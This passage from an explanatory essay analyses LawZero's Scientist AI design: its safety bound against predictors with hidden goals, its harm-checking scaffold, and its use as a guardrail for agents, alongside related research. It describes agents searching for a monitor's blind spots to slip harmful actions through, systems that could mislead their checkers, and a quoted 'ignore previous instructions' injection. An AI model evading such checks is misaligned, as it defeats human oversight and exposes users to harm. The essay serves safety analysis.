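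Training that doesn't favour dangerous predictors could still produce one by accident. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of this. It calls a predictor *dangerous* if, even with the scaffold's harm check in place, using it would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than an acceptable amount, compared with never answering anything. At every training step $t$,

$$\nu_t\{Q: Q \text{ is dangerous}\}\;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

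The left side is the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor by step $t$. If we sort all the networks that training might start from into groups with similar total error, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous networks within a group. If no group starts with more than one dangerous network in a billion, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

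The proof takes a few lines, because the overall probability is an average over the groups and no group's probability exceeds the product. The hard part is showing that both numbers are small.

The argument that dangerous predictors are rare begins with harms that require many mistakes in the same direction. Suppose a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and *H* is severe harm to many users who were healthy at the start. For *H* to occur, the predictor might have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

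The researchers offer that figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. I think the figure is misleading because a neural network's mistakes often have a common cause. If one predictor in 100 had failed to learn that flattery can harm people, it might make most of the 10,000 mistakes for that reason, and the share would be closer to 1% than to 10^−20,000. The researchers would count such a predictor as dangerous and expect it to be rare, but they don't estimate its frequency for any real harm.

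The other assumption is that nothing in the training signal favours dangerous predictors. Training that rewarded outcomes in the world might find a dangerous predictor even if such predictors were rare. Training that rewards only a good fit to fixed data could favour one only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something that improves the score. The researchers expect such correlations to be weak, and suggest checking whether any information available to the training program, such as the size of its adjustments, helps to identify dangerous predictors.

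People could show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is large by finding many dangerous predictors with similar total error, but a failed search wouldn't show that it is small. Direct sampling won't help much either, because people would use trained networks, and a network with random settings almost never performs as well as a trained one.

Readers who doubt these assumptions may still accept a simpler argument. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the Bayesian posterior, so the system will be safe if the posterior is. Bengio and colleagues had already argued in 2025 that more computing power would make Scientist AI safer, because its training objective has only one best solution. This argument does not cover the intermediate predictors produced during training.

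Both arguments also depend on the harm check working over a long series of answers, even when the predictor is perfectly honest. If the check blocks only answers that raise the log-odds of harm by more than 0.5, ten answers that each raise them by 0.4 would all pass. If their effects added up, the chance of harm could rise from 0.1% to about 5%. The researchers list this requirement as something developers must check or assume, and suggest giving the system a total risk budget.

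### What the argument excludes

The bound covers only harm from hidden goals in the predictor itself. It doesn't cover misuse, such as a poisoner splitting a question about Somarel into several innocent-looking ones. It also doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power. If the records contain almost nothing about patients with kidney disease, the predictor may badly underestimate their risk even if it has no hidden goals.

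The researchers also leave out several predictors working together, attacks through specially written questions, and data chosen to steer the answers. But they expect contextualization to help against hidden instructions. If a web page contains "ignore previous instructions", the system would record only that the page contained those words.

For a hospital pharmacist, a predictor that makes unintentional errors is probably a bigger danger than one with a secret plan. The bound matters more for a future system capable enough to mislead the people checking it. It doesn't fully protect against such a system, because the network might contain knowledge that the Explainer's statements can't express. The researchers say their design only partly solves this problem.

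### What a predictor could be used for

Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI to help scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help researchers build more capable AI safely. They argue that a system can generate hypotheses and design good experiments without human-like agency.

In the Somarel example, the Explainer's suggestion about blood levels is already a hypothesis, and the hospital could test it by taking blood samples in the morning. By the predictor's estimates, the result would either raise the probability from 66% to 90% or lower it to 30%. A survey of how well patients slept might move it only to 68% or 64%. A short program could rank the possible experiments by how much they are likely to change the estimate, and the pharmacist could choose one. This would provide some of the advantage agents get from choosing their own data, but not where learning takes thousands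 of quick steps.

The quality of such help would depend on the Explainer, because a program can only rank experiments that somebody or something has thought of. The theorem doesn't cover how good the Explainer's ideas would be.

LawZero's first practical aim is to use the predictor to check AI agents' actions. When an agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the chance of harm, and the scaffold blocks the action if the risk is too high. This could be much faster than asking a person to approve every step.

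A checker for agents faces a harder test than one for ordinary questions, however. If the predictor misses one harmful action in 1,000, and an agent trying to get round a restriction attempts 1,000 different harmful actions, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through, assuming the misses are independent. The safety bound offers little reassurance here, because an agent that searches for the predictor's errors doesn't need them to line up by accident. Theorists also showed in 2025 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filters much less powerful than the model they guard can't reliably block every harmful request.

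### Where the agency goes

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that an AI system built around a predictor can run experiments, search for information and use tools, as long as the predictor itself doesn't acquire goals. The scaffold around the predictor can search a database or run a simulation, following criteria that people have written down and can audit. This answers the objection that a pure predictor can't compete with AI systems that do these things.

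Under the Scientist AI proposal, the predictor may use a tool only to improve its answer to the current question, and any document the tool finds must be contextualized first. If a learned model chooses the tools, its developers must reward it for making the predictions more accurate, not for effects in the world. Training the predictor itself on the results of its own actions would violate the design.

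For the pharmacist's question, these conditions would keep the system low in agency. It might look up three more trials and recalculate the 66%, then stop. But a drug company could put the predictor in a loop, like the one for paperclips, that keeps taking whichever action is most likely to increase sales of Somarel. The researchers leave the safety of such systems to later work.

An auditor could at least read the goal in the drug company's loop, whereas a trained agent's goal might be impossible to discover from its internal numbers. But if the loop compares thousands of plans, it will tend to pick plans whose risks the predictor has underestimated, because those plans look better than they are.

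Even a system that only answers questions may have to make choices. In the earlier example of the bank, the scaffold would have to choose among three self-fulfilling forecasts (10%, 60% and 90%). Its written rules might require the one with the least risk of harm. Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that any such choice is a form of agency, because it determines what happens based on criteria that weren't in the question.

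Heitzig proposes that the system report a range instead. If the chance of a run would be 30% without any forecast, and customers react to ranges in a sufficiently regular way, the system would report 10–30%. If it would be 70% without a forecast, the system would report 70–90%. A fixed mathematical rule determines each range, so the system has nothing to choose. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling forecast would give 10–90%, which is too wide to be much use to a customer.

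Heitzig also rejects Bengio and colleagues' 2025 suggestion that the system forecast as if nobody would see the answer. For a bank, I would rather have a written rule that prefers the safer forecast. This gives the system a little agency, but people can see the rule and argue about it.

### What exists so far

LawZero hasn't published a working prototype of Scientist AI or any test of one, so its performance can't yet be compared with that of agents. The 2026 paper contains no experiments. The experimental work on LawZero's research page addresses a different question, whether ordinary language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

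LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA was donating computing resources to train and evaluate parts of Scientist AI. Two months later, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, according to LawZero (2026).

The closest thing to a test comes from outside LawZero and uses ordinary models. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) measured whether these models' probabilities are consistent in the way that Scientist AI's training is meant to ensure. In one type of question, a model receives reports about a claim and each source's record of past accuracy, then estimates the chance that the claim is true. In separate conversations, it estimates the chance that a source is careful, and the chance that the claim is true if the source is careful or careless. The direct answer should match the average calculated from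 the other answers, as in the Somarel example.

Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its own averages by a mean of only 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9 points. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest gap, 0.37 in log-odds, or about nine points for an answer near 50%. All the models were nearly consistent on artificial problems that stated every number. The gaps were larger when a claim had several connected parts, or when the evidence was given in words such as "usually".

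These results weaken one reason for building Scientist AI, because the best ordinary models are already nearly consistent on small problems without special training. But consistent answers can still be inaccurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers differed from the truth by an average of 0.34 in log-odds, about four times its gap, although some of that error was unavoidable when the evidence was vague. The test also can't show whether a model has hidden goals, which Scientist AI's training is mainly meant to prevent.

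Potash also found that, in every model, answers tended to be further from the truth when the gap between the quick answer and the averaged one was larger. A guardrail could therefore treat a large gap as a warning and withhold the answer or pass it to a person, even when the correct answer is unknown.

### The unfinished rewriting method

The design depends on contextualization, but *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* specifies only what the method must achieve, not a finished algorithm. Some cases are easy, such as recording who wrote a leaflet, but others need judgement. If a trial's data file contains results that a researcher invented, a program that accepts the file as direct measurement will give the predictor a false fact. But a program that treats every data file as a claim leaves the predictor with very few facts to learn from.

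Outside mathematics and the formal sciences, nearly all text consists of claims. The predictor might therefore learn to treat "Somarel causes falls" as meaning "medical authorities would say that Somarel causes falls". The two statements are usually either both true or both false, so the mistake could go unnoticed until the authorities were wrong.

The researchers' main defence is that the Explainer must always consider whether a claim is true when it explains why someone made it. They expect a single fact about Somarel to explain the trial, the nurse's complaint and a later warning more simply than three separate accounts of what people say. This is plausible, but they present it as an assumption to test. A developer could test it by comparing the predictor's answers to otherwise identical questions, one about the fact and one about what people claim, particularly on topics where experts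 have turned out to be wrong.

### The cost of competing with agents

The predictor also can't start from an existing language model, a shortcut most developers use, because all its training data must go through contextualization first. The researchers argue that the rewritten data keep all the information in the original text, so the predictor could match an ordinary model with the same amount of computing, but nobody has tested this. They suggest that adapting an existing language model could provide early evidence, though the result wouldn't be the full design.

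Running the system could also take a lot of computation. Suppose a guardrail checks a coding agent through a project of 500 actions, estimating the harm from allowing each action and the harm from blocking it. If each estimate averages over ten possible explanations, and each explanation needs three probabilities, the guardrail makes 500 × 2 × 10 × 3 = 30,000 predictions. Developers could reduce this number by checking only actions that might do serious harm, but they would need a reliable way to identify them.

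A company can avoid the guardrail's cost and delay by running the same agent without it. Hospitals and banks might still pay for the guardrail, because one bad action can cost them far more than the checks. A company racing to release a product first would have less reason to use one, unless its customers or the law required it. The predictor may therefore have its best chance of wide use as a guardrail for agents, which would make those agents safer without reducing their agency.

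### Ratings

| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning | Best evidence of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI predictor | Low | Low | Low | Low | None yet, as LawZero has published no working system |
| Predictor with its scaffold, used as a guardrail | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | None yet, with first demonstrations planned for 2027 |

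These ratings describe the design and would need checking against a real system. The predictor rates low on underspecification because every request is for the probability of a statement under given conditions. Its low rating for goal-directedness depends on consequence-invariant training working as the researchers expect.

The guardrail rates medium on directness because it can block another system's action without anyone's approval. It also rates medium on goal-directedness because the scaffold has the goal of preventing harm and uses predictions of harm to decide which actions to allow, although people wrote that goal and can read it. It does little planning because it evaluates actions one at a time. If the scaffold instead repeatedly chose and carried out its own actions, the same predictor would be part of a system that could rate high on all four features.
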